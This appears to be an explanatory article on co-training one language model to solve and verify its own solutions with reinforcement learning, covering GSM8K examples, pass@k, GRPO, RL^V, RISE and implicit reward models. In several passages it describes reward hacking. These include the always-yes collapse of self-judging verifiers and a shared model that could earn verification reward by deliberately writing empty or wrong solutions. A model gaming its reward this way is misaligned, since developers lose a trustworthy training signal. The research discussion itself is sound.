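# Training one language model to both solve problems and verify its own solutions

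## What generators and verifiers are, and how reinforcement learning trains them

A large language model can write a solution to a problem in mathematics or programming, and it can also judge whether a solution is correct. Researchers call a model that writes solutions a generator and one that judges them a verifier. Generators and verifiers used to be mostly separate networks. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train one model to do both in the same run of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts to make them more likely. The verifier is then always trained on solutions that the model currently produces.

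A verifier is useful because a wrong solution can still read well. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems. In one problem, Tim replaces a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month with streaming services, and the task is to work out how much he saves. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but Tim gets 20% off for bundling them. The bundle comes to 80% of 20 dollars, which is 16, so Tim pays 26 dollars and saves 34. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a model's solution that reads well but overlooks the word "each", so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars and arrives at savings of 42.

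Language models pick each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random, so repeated runs on one problem give different solutions. Suppose six runs on Tim's problem turn out as follows, with made-up scores between 0 and 1 from a verifier:

| Solution | Final answer | Correct? | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | no | 0.30 |
| B | 42 | no | 0.25 |
| C | 42 | no | 0.20 |
| D | 34 | yes | 0.80 |
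| E | 34 | yes | 0.70 |
| F | 30 | no | 0.85 |

Solutions A, B and C contain the 8-dollar mistake, and F leaves out the discount. Someone choosing a single answer to give Tim can see the six solutions but not the "Correct?" column, and can use the verifier's scores as an imperfect substitute for that column.

### What a verifier outputs

The verifier's output on a solution is called its verdict, which can be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two solutions.

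Most trained verifiers before 2024 were discriminative, meaning that they took a problem and a solution and output only an estimated probability that the solution was correct. A generative verifier writes text, so it can go through the solution step by step, work out what each step should have given, and finish with "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on the 42-dollar solution. The discriminative verifier gave it a score of 0.999, while their generative verifier, which wrote out that the two services cost 20 dollars before the discount, gave it 0.0015.

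Zhang and colleagues chose that example to illustrate their point, and the average difference between the two kinds of verifier is smaller. They trained both kinds on grade-school problems and used them to pick solutions to questions from MMLU, a multi-subject exam benchmark. On elementary mathematics, the discriminative verifier picked a correct solution 90.6% of the time and the generative verifier 91.1%. On abstract algebra, the figures were 50% and 53.5%. The generative scores also took a lot of computation, because each was an average over 32 separately written checks.

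*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) also separates outcome verifiers, which judge whether the solution as a whole is correct, from process verifiers, which judge every step. Outcome verifiers are easier to train because an answer key is enough to label the examples, while labelling steps by hand takes a lot of work.

The scores in the table are pointwise, meaning that the verifier receives one solution at a time. In pairwise verification, it compares two solutions side by side. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *V1* that comparison is easier, because a 7 out of 10 can mean different things from one call to the next, and plausible but wrong solutions (F in the table) tend to get high scores in isolation. In their tests on code and mathematics, choosing solutions by pairwise comparison raised accuracy by up to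 10% over pointwise scoring on the same ten-point scale. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six solutions to 120 for 16. Singh and colleagues therefore use a tournament that mostly matches solutions with similar standings, so that one to three comparisons per solution are enough.

### What a verdict is good for

The simplest use of a verdict is to choose among samples, as with Tim's six solutions. A verdict can also serve as feedback, with the generator using the criticism to revise its earlier solution, perhaps over several rounds. Choosing and revising both happen after training and do not change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The third use is as a reward during training, where the verdict helps determine the weights. A mistaken verdict then does more lasting damage, because it can teach the generator to repeat the mistake.

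How much there is to gain from choosing depends on two quantities. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct; on Tim's problem the estimate is 2 out of 6, or about 0.33. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

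pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Tim's six solutions form 15 pairs, and 6 of those pairs contain no correct solution, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. Pass@3 is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, and any five of the six must include D or E, so pass@5 is 1. (The tempting shortcut of putting 0.33 into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0.56; Chen and colleagues show that this estimator is biased.) A benchmark's pass@N is the average over its problems.

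Pass@N is a ceiling on selection, since no rule can find a correct solution in a pool that has none. Simple rules can fall well short of it. Codex-S, a code-writing model that Chen and colleagues trained, solved 37.7% of their test problems with a single sample. When they drew 100 samples per problem and used the unit tests to pick one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. A good verifier could recover up to 33 percentage points, the gap between these two selection methods.

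Three selection rules recur in this literature, and Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, compare all of them. On Tim's problem they happen to give three different answers:

- Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer and needs no verifier. Here 42 wins with three votes, which is wrong.
- Best-of-N returns the solution with the highest verifier score. That is F, with 30, also wrong.
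- Weighted voting adds up the verifier's scores for each final answer. The total is 0.75 for 42, 0.85 for 30 and 1.50 for 34, so it returns 34.

Weighted voting does best with these made-up scores, but another rule would do best with other numbers. Majority voting fails when the generator often makes the same mistake, and best-of-N fails when the verifier makes one large mistake. Weighted voting gives some protection against both. On problems from AIME, an American high-school competition, Sareen and colleagues found that weighted voting beat the other two rules with eight or more samples.

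Plain majority voting can still work well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that it raised their model R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 86.7% without a verifier. But voting needs final answers that can be compared. Two correct programs for the same task rarely match line by line, so selection depends on tests or a verifier for code, and even more so for open-ended writing.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

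Selection does not change the generator. To improve it, most current work on reasoning uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models. Developers had earlier scored a model's responses with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that checks the answer.

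In one round of RLVR on a mathematics problem, the model writes a solution, and a short program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. A match receives a fixed reward, usually 1, and anything else receives 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make solutions like the rewarded ones more probable. A penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a reference copy keeps the model from changing too much. For programming problems, a test suite replaces the answer key.

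The same scheme can train a verifier. The model judges whether a solution is correct and earns the reward if its verdict matches the ground-truth label. This label comes from a source outside the model, such as an answer key or a test suite.

Automatic checks are crude verifiers that make two kinds of error, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat separately in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A false negative rejects a correct answer, as when the key has "2 hours" and the solution ends in "120 minutes". A false positive accepts a wrong answer. Cobbe and colleagues had already noticed a related weakness in labels based on final answers, which count some solutions as correct even though they reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

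DeepSeek-AI nevertheless chose such checks over a neural reward model for reasoning tasks. It said it did so to avoid reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. It had seen this happen with neural reward models in large training runs, and retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computation.

### Group-relative policy optimization

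If a model nearly always solves a problem, solving it again is no reason to change the model. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward the model receives. The difference is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, estimates the baseline with an extra network that is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the extra network and calculates the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem.

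1. The model writes a group of G solutions to one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. The checker gives each solution i a reward rᵢ.
3. Each solution gets the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group.
4. Every token of a solution inherits that solution's advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the gain from pushing a token's probability far beyond its value at sampling time.
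5. The updated model writes the next groups.

Suppose solutions A, B, D and E from Tim's problem form a group of four. Their rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. D and E each get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and A and B each get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. If only one of the four were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct solution would then get about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58, so a correct solution gets a stronger push when correct solutions are rarer in its group.

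If all four solutions are correct, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. They also proved that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the overall strength of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, so it peaks when half of the solutions are correct.

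Two popular variants change how the algorithm handles the standard deviation. DAPO replaces unanimous groups by sampling more problems. Dr. GRPO skips the division in step 3, which shifts training away from very hard and very easy problems. When one of 16 solutions is correct, the update's coefficient is about half its value for an even split under GRPO, and about a quarter under Dr. GRPO.

### On-policy training

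In step 1, the solutions come from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning researchers call that model the policy, and training is on-policy when the policy generates the data it trains on. Training on solutions from another model, or from an older version of the same model, is off-policy.

Real runs are rarely on-policy in the strict sense. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Developers usually generate solutions with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same text even when the weights are identical. Many systems also generate and train at the same time, so the copy of the model that generates solutions lags behind the copy being trained. Batching adds a further delay. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each round of sampling produced 8,192 solutions, which the trainer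 used in 16 batches, so the weights had changed 15 times by the time it reached the last batch.

Small lags seem to do little harm, and Ritter and colleagues trained successfully with lags of more than 400 updates using an algorithm built to tolerate them. Never refreshing the data, however, can hurt training. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions. One used solutions sampled once from the starting model, and the other sampled new solutions as training went on. The results were close at first, but fresh sampling later did clearly better. This is consistent with the model having moved further and further from the version that wrote the stored solutions. The experiment concerned generators, so it does not settle whether a verifier needs fresh solutions too.

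### From a separate verifier to one network

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for training verifiers that later work followed. They fine-tuned a model on GSM8K for two passes through the data, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They then trained a second model to predict the labels. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. The generator and verifier, with 6 billion parameters each, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned generator of 175 billion parameters working alone.

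Accuracy rose with the number of sampled solutions until about 400 per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that sampling more solutions eventually produces wrong ones that happen to score highly. Solution F is a small example of this.

Two of Cobbe and colleagues' design choices already suggested that the generator and verifier could share a network. The verifier kept a language-modelling loss, so it continued learning to predict the text of solutions while it learned to judge them. This worked better than training on judgments alone. The verifier also did slightly better when it started from the generator's weights rather than those of the original pretrained model. They suspected that having learned how the generator writes helps the verifier score its solutions. They still used two networks to prevent the generator from overfitting, but said that combining them should be possible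 in principle. *Generate & Rank*, by Shen and colleagues, appeared at about the same time and did train one model to generate and rank solutions, but these were mathematical expressions rather than ordinary language.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues made it straightforward to train one network as both generator and verifier. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had needed a small added component to turn the network's output into a score. Zhang and colleagues instead put the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after the solution and trained the model to predict the right next word. The score is the probability of "Yes". Verification thus becomes next-token prediction, the same task as writing a solution, so examples of both can go into one training set, with a weight λ that sets the balance between them. The prompt then determines which job the network does.

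In Zhang and colleagues' best-known result, selection by a generative verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. This is weaker evidence for sharing one model between solving and verifying than it may seem, because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions and a much smaller Gemma 2 model judged them. The evidence for sharing comes from separate comparisons. Adding correct solutions to the verifier's training data improved its verdicts, though adding too many made them worse. Adding written-out verification examples to a generator's training data improved its pass@N. All of this training was supervised and used stored examples, and Zhang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to later work.

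The methods of 2025 and 2026 build directly on both of these older papers, although GSM8K has long been too easy to separate strong models. Sareen and colleagues add Zhang and colleagues' Yes-or-No training to a reinforcement learning run and apply it to the solutions the run has just produced. Singh and colleagues also train one model as both generator and verifier, using pairs of its current solutions for verification.

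## Three choices behind co-training: weights, data and labels

Co-training means training the generating and verifying abilities in the same run, usually in one model. The obvious alternative is a separate verifier like the one that Cobbe and colleagues built. Comparing the two sounds like a single question, but it changes several things at once. Cobbe and colleagues used a second network, and they also trained it on stored solutions. If a co-trained verifier did better than theirs, the cause could be the shared network, the fresher solutions, or both. ("Co-training" also has an older meaning in semi-supervised learning, where Blum and Mitchell (1998) used it for two classifiers that rely on different features of the same examples and label new examples for each other.)

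### Weights, data and labels

A shared-weight verifier is the same network as the generator with a different prompt. A separate verifier has its own weights, even if it started as a copy of the generator. The difference matters most during training, because with shared weights, a step meant to improve verification also changes how the model solves problems, for better or worse.

The verifier's training data can be online or offline. Online data are solutions that the current version of the generator writes during training. Offline data come from before training, from an earlier version or another model. It is easy to confuse "online" with "in-distribution", which means that the verifier trains on the same kind of solutions that it will have to judge in use. Cobbe and colleagues' data were offline but close to in-distribution, because the same finished generator wrote both the stored solutions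 and the ones that the verifier later judged. Offline data go stale only if the generator keeps changing. (The match was not perfect, because the generator had practised on the training problems but not on the test problems.)

Labels can come from an answer key or from the model itself. Without an answer key, a common method is to treat the majority answer among the model's solutions as correct. On Tim's cable problem, a majority vote would label the three 42-dollar solutions correct and the two 34-dollar ones incorrect, so the verifier would learn to approve the mistake in the 42-dollar solutions.

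Zhang and colleagues trained one network to both solve and verify, using stored solutions. *RL Tango* (2025) instead uses two networks and current solutions. In *CoVerRL* (2026), Pan, Yan and colleagues use one network and current solutions, but take their labels from majority voting.

Other classifications don't make these distinctions. Venktesh V and colleagues sort verifiers by kind of supervision, type of training data and form of output. Their data types are human annotations, model-written solutions and symbolic derivations, so stored and fresh solutions count as the same type. Their description of self-verification covers both models that judge their own outputs and models that judge a fixed generator's outputs.

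### Does the verdict affect the generator's reward?

A verifier's mistakes can do more damage if its verdicts affect the generator's reward, because the generator can then learn to repeat those mistakes.

In three of the shared-weight methods, an answer key or a test suite, rather than the verifier's verdict, decides the generator's reward for a solution. These methods are RL^V, by Sareen and colleagues; V1-PairRL, by Singh and colleagues; and RISE, which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Trust, But Verify*. In self-trained verification, which Wu and Raghunathan (2026) propose in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, the verifier's feedback goes into the generator's prompt, but the reward still depends on the answer key.

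Verdicts have more influence in the remaining systems. Pan and colleagues drop a problem from training if most of the verifier's checks reject the majority answer. *RL Tango* adds the verifier's judgments of individual steps to the reward for a correct final answer. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the model checks its own response against a list of requirements, and its verdicts determine the reward.

| System | Weights | Solutions for the verifier | Source of labels | Do verdicts affect the generator's reward? |
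|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | separate | offline | answer key | no |
| RL^V, Sareen and colleagues | shared | online | answer key | no |
| RISE, Liu and colleagues | shared | online | answer key | no |
| V1-PairRL, Singh and colleagues | shared | online | test suite | no |
| *RL Tango* | separate | online | answer key | yes, together with the answer key |
| Self-trained verification, Wu and Raghunathan | separate | from a fixed generator | reference solutions | no, but feedback enters the prompt |
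| CoVerRL, Pan and colleagues | shared | online | majority vote | indirectly, by filtering problems |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | shared | online | the model's own checklist verdicts | yes, they are the reward |

The system in the last row is the most vulnerable to always-yes collapse. *Soft-SVeRL* describes this collapse, in which the model approves nearly every response, good or bad, and the generator no longer gets a useful signal. *RL Tango* also uses verdicts in the reward, but it trains the verifier against an answer key, so approving a wrong solution lowers the verifier's reward. Using verdicts in the reward without ground-truth labels therefore seems to be the riskiest combination.

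A "no" in the last column does not remove the risk entirely when the two roles share weights. Singh and colleagues warn that if the model trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, it can earn verification reward by writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, which are easy to reject. The generator's reward does not encourage this, but the verification reward changes the same weights. Singh and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least one correct solution.

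No two systems in the table differ only in their weights, or only in whether their data are online. RL^V and *RL Tango*, for example, differ both in their weights and in how verdicts affect the reward. Comparing the systems' published results therefore can't show which choice mattered. Finding out requires ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

### Hard cases

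When it is unclear whether a design's two roles share weights, a useful test is whether a training step on verification can change the solutions the model writes.

**A scoring head on a shared network.** A scoring head is a small component added to a network to produce a score. The one in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had only two trainable numbers, which shifted and scaled the network's output for one reserved token. When a generator has such a head, the weights count as shared if verification training also adjusts the layers underneath, because that changes the solutions too. Training only the head leaves the solutions unchanged. Sareen and colleagues added separate heads to the generator in a reinforcement learning run. The resulting models were worse at both solving and verifying than a model that answered a Yes-or-No question about each solution. How the verdict is produced can therefore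 matter even when nearly all the weights are shared.

**Two adapters on one base model.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the base model stays frozen. A system with one adapter for solving and another for verifying needs little more memory than a single model. But training one adapter doesn't change the other, so this design would give up any transfer of skill between the roles. People who argue for sharing weights often cite both this transfer and the memory savings.

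**A verifier copied from the generator at intervals.** Suppose developers replace a separate verifier every thousand steps with a copy of the current generator, then train the copy to verify. The two networks start out identical, but their weights differ from the next update on. This is still a separate verifier, because verification training never changes the generator. Copying may still help, since Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did slightly better when it started from the generator's weights. But every new copy discards what the previous verifier had learned. In one experiment, Wu and Raghunathan copied just once, training the generator until it stopped improving and then starting the verifier from its weights.

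**Training can alternate between the roles.** *RL Tango* trains the generator for some number of steps, then the verifier, and repeats the cycle. A single shared network could follow the same schedule. Alternation counts as co-training if the turns are short enough that the verifier always trains on nearly current solutions. With very long turns, it becomes staged training. Wu and Raghunathan train a verifier on a fixed generator's solutions, freeze it, and then train the generator with its feedback. In that last stage, the generator moves away from the version whose solutions the verifier learned to judge. They suggest that developers could repeat the process. With shorter stages, this would become alternation, though there is no obvious cutoff between the two.

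For comparison with RL^V, Sareen and colleagues also trained a separate verifier on solutions logged during the same reinforcement learning run. These data are offline because the verifier trains on stored solutions, but they come from the generator as it changed during training, not from the starting model alone. Comparing online data with such a log therefore tests something different from comparing online data with the starting model's solutions.

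### Implicit reward models

A shared-weight verifier still performs two tasks, with a different prompt for each. In an implicit reward model, generating and judging are the same function, because the score of a solution comes directly from the probability that the model would write it:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the problem and y is a solution. π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a reference model, normally the model before this training. The positive constant β sets the scale. The score is positive if training has made y more probable and negative if it has made y less probable.

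The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Training uses pairs of a preferred solution y⁺ and a rejected solution y⁻, and minimises

−ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. Raising a solution's score means raising its probability relative to the reference, so there is no way to train the verifier and leave the generator alone. The weights are therefore as shared as they can be, while the data can still be online or offline and the labels can still come from any source.

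Implicit reward models tend to rank solutions less accurately than explicit ones, which put a scoring head on the same kind of network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit reward model can check solutions without being able to find them. This contradicts one proposed explanation for the gap, which was that implicit reward models must be able to find solutions as well as check them, and finding a solution is often harder.

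Tim's problem shows why. Suppose the reference model writes one wrong solution, with the answer 42 dollars, 40 times in a million attempts, and one correct solution, with the answer 34 dollars, once in a million. (Real probabilities of whole solutions are far smaller.) After training, the model writes the wrong solution 20 times in a million and the correct one 3 times. With β = 0.1, the correct solution scores 0.1 × ln 3, about 0.11, and the wrong one scores 0.1 × ln 0.5, about −0.07. The model now ranks the two correctly, but it is still almost seven times as likely to write the wrong one.

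Razin and colleagues' theorem makes this general. They call a scoring function a verifier with margin δ if every correct solution to a problem scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. An implicit reward model can achieve this even if, for every problem x,

π(correct|x) ≤ π_ref(correct|x) · exp(δ/β)

where "correct" stands for all correct solutions together. In other words, a perfect verifier's chance of solving a problem need not exceed the reference model's chance by more than a constant factor.

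We can construct such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability for each correct solution by exp(δ/β), then dividing all the probabilities by their sum so that they total 1. The division shifts all the scores for a problem by the same amount, so the gap between correct and incorrect solutions is exactly δ. The division also can't raise any probability, so the chance of solving the problem grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 5, that factor is about 148. A reference model that solves a problem once in a trillion attempts could then become a perfect verifier while solving it at most about 148 times in a trillion.

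Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of success shrinks no faster than polynomially as problems get longer. A corollary is that if the reference model is not an efficient generator, an implicit reward model can be a perfect verifier and still not be an efficient generator.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and an explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time.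 When the implicit model generated routes, none were valid, even for the networks it had trained on.

The need to generate therefore does not explain why implicit reward models generalise poorly. Razin and colleagues' explanation is that these models depend too much on the exact words of a solution. An explicit reward model scores a solution from the network's internal representation of the whole text. Two solutions that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and the probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position must sum to 1. Making "Tim saves 34 dollars" more probable can therefore make "Tim keeps 34 dollars" less probable and lower its score.

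Razin and colleagues derived this for networks whose internal representations stay fixed, but it also held in experiments that trained all the weights. In one experiment, models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In a more realistic test with six models trained on general chat data, the explicit models were right on 75% of new examples of the same kind, compared with 65% for the implicit ones. The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, at 72% against 62%.

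The weakness these results show seems to come from using a solution's probability as its score, so they are not evidence against shared-weight verifiers in general. Razin and colleagues also tested models that answer a Yes-or-No question about a response, as RL^V does, and their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for these too. But the theorem raises a doubt about co-training. If a model can learn to verify without learning to solve, training it to verify won't necessarily make it a better solver.

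### The argument for online co-training

Singh and colleagues argue that generation and verification should develop together, because the generator's solutions change as it improves and the verifier has to keep up. The full argument, which includes other researchers' claims about sharing weights, has five premises. The section that tests each premise is in brackets.

1. Verifiers do worse on solutions that are unlike those they trained on. ("Does the verifier need the current generator's solutions?")
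2. The generator's solutions change during training. ("Does the verifier need the current generator's solutions?")
3. Online data follow this change, so the verifier keeps training on the kind of solutions it will have to judge. ("Does the verifier need the current generator's solutions?")
4. Sharing weights between the two roles costs little and helps. ("One shared model or a separate verifier")
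5. When one run trains both abilities, both improve. ("Do solving and verifying improve together?")

The conclusion is that developers should train one model to solve and to verify in the same run, on its own current solutions.

The claims about changing solutions support online data, and the claims about sharing weights support using one network, but a reader can accept either set without the other. *RL Tango* uses online data with two networks. Zhang and colleagues had already expected solving and verifying to help each other when they trained one network on stored solutions.

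The case for online data also depends on when the verifier is needed. If developers use it only after training, they could finish the generator first, sample solutions from the final version, and train the verifier on those, roughly as Cobbe and colleagues did. Such data are also close to in-distribution, so the case for online data then rests on saving compute. Sareen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning already produces large numbers of labelled solutions, so training a verifier on them takes no extra sampling. The argument for online data is stronger if the verifier's verdicts affect the generator during training, as in *RL Tango*, because the verifier can't then be left until the generator is finished.

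When the solver and verifier share weights, the extra computation needed for verification depends on how much the verifier writes. Sareen and colleagues' verifier gives a one-word verdict, and they report that it needs no extra memory and very little computation. Singh and colleagues' model writes out full verification responses. They allowed eight responses per problem in total and used four for verification, which left four for solving.

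Pan and colleagues provide some direct support for the claim that both abilities improve, reporting gains in both for all three models they trained. But *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the effect of verifier training on the generator as still largely unexplored, and Razin and colleagues' theorem means the improvement can't be taken for granted.

Besides its five premises, the argument requires a way to label the current solutions correctly for the verifier. Without an answer key, even fresh solutions can be labeled incorrectly, as in Tim's problem. "When the model's own verdicts become its reward" examines what happens then.

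## How one model is trained to solve and to verify in the same run

Reinforcement learning with an answer key or a test suite already labels every solution as correct or incorrect. Co-training uses each label again to check whether the model's verdict on that solution was right.

Models need the practice. They frequently judge their own wrong solutions to be correct, as *FABSVer* (2026) and several earlier papers point out. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judge its own solutions to the 500 competition problems of the MATH500 benchmark. It recognised only 14.3% of the wrong solutions as wrong. (It also approved only 57.8% of the correct ones, so some of its replies probably contained no usable verdict.)

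### One training step

The methods differ in detail, but most follow this pattern:

1. The model samples several solutions to each problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs the tests, and labels the solution 1 or 0. This label is also the solution's reward.
3. A fixed template turns the problem and one solution into a verification prompt. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes each example as a triple of problem, solution and label. The model sees the problem and the solution but not the label.
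4. The same model samples verdicts, usually after some written analysis.
5. Each verdict earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
6. The training algorithm computes advantages for the solutions and the verdicts, and updates the one set of weights.

Solution B to Tim's cable problem gives the wrong answer, 42 dollars, and had an advantage of −1 in its group. Suppose step 3 puts it into a verification prompt and the model writes four verdicts, three "No" and one "Yes". B's label is 0, so each "No" gets a reward of 1 and the "Yes" gets 0. Under the GRPO formula, each "No" then has an advantage of about +0.58 and the "Yes" has about −1.73.

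The update makes solution B, which the model wrote, less probable. The same update also uses B as part of the prompt for four verdicts. Training doesn't adjust the probability of text in a prompt, so a correct verdict on B doesn't reward the model for having written B.

| Text | When the model solves | When the model verifies | Reward that acts on its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | prompt | prompt | none |
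| Solution | output | prompt | correctness of the solution |
| Verdict, with its analysis | absent | output | agreement with the label |

Keeping the rewards apart in this way settles only which tokens get credit, since both rewards still change the same weights.

The verification reward is also fairly crude, since it depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. If the model correctly rejects solution B but does so because it wrongly believes that Netflix costs 12 dollars, it still earns full reward.

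### RL^V: a supervised loss on "Yes" and "No"

Sareen and colleagues leave out steps 4 and 5. Their method, RL^V, instead uses the supervised Yes-or-No training of Zhang and colleagues' verifier. The joint objective, which training maximises, is

J(θ) = J_RL(θ) + λ · J_Verify(θ)

J_Verify(θ) = average of ln π_θ(c | x, y, I)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. I is the Yes-or-No question, and c is "Yes" for a correct solution and "No" for an incorrect one.

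The supervised loss has an advantage when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 1% on an incorrect solution. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce "No" until the model samples it, while the supervised loss raises its probability every time. For a one-word verdict, the supervised loss's average push on "No" is 100 times as strong as that of a plain 0-or-1 reward. But the supervised loss doesn't teach the model to reason about the solution before judging it. Sareen and colleagues say that this would take either examples of written checks or reinforcement learning on the verdicts.

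The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on the MATH competition problems, which took three hours on four GPUs. They trained a comparison model with the same reinforcement learning but without the verification loss, then asked it the same Yes-or-No question. With weighted voting over 512 solutions per problem, RL^V's accuracy on MATH500 was 4% higher than the comparison model's. RL^V also used samples up to 32 times as efficiently. On graduate-level physics questions, which neither model had trained on, the gain was more than 10%.

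Those results came from training with leave-one-out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. With this algorithm, RL^V also improved pass@1 for both the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model.

The effect of the weight λ depends on the algorithm. With GRPO, raising λ lifted verification accuracy from about 50% to about 80% on a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, where guessing gives 50%. But the share of problems the model solved fell from about 54% to about 35%. The verification loss clearly affected how the model generates solutions, even though it is never applied to solution tokens. With leave-one-out PPO, verification improved by a similar amount, and solving was best at a λ of about 1 and only slightly worse above that. The reason for the difference is unclear, so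 a λ that works with one algorithm could make the model much worse at solving problems with another. Sareen and colleagues also increased λ gradually over the first three quarters of training.

### RISE: solving and verifying in one batch

RISE treats verification as another kind of problem, whose answer is a score. Liu and colleagues give a solution a score of 1 if its final answer is correct, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if the model did not put the answer in the required box. The verification prompt includes these rules and asks the model to analyse the solution and predict its score. For the 42-dollar solution to Tim's problem, the correct prediction is −0.5. The program that checks solutions also scores the prediction by the same rules, so predicting −0.5 earns 1 and predicting 1 earns −0.5.

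In each step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, or 8,192 in total. RISE picks 128 of these and samples eight verdicts on each. All the solutions and verdicts go into one batch B, and the objective is the ordinary PPO objective averaged over it:

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ; B), where B = solving attempts ∪ verification attempts

The number of verification prompts sets the balance between solving and verifying, because there is no weighting coefficient λ. Both tasks also share the extra network that PPO uses to estimate the baseline.

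Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the accuracy a verifier would get by rejecting every solution the RISE model wrote, if all of them had a boxed answer.

| Parameters | Solving, RL only | Solving, RISE | Verifying, RL only | Verifying, RISE | Rejecting everything |
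|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7 billion | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Without verification training, each model is only slightly more accurate as a verifier than as a solver, which is about the accuracy it would get by approving nearly every solution. RISE clearly fixed this, but the smallest model learned less than its gain in accuracy suggests, because it could have done just as well by always answering "wrong". On AIME 2024, it solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85% of its solutions correctly, while rejecting every solution would have been correct about 97% of the time.

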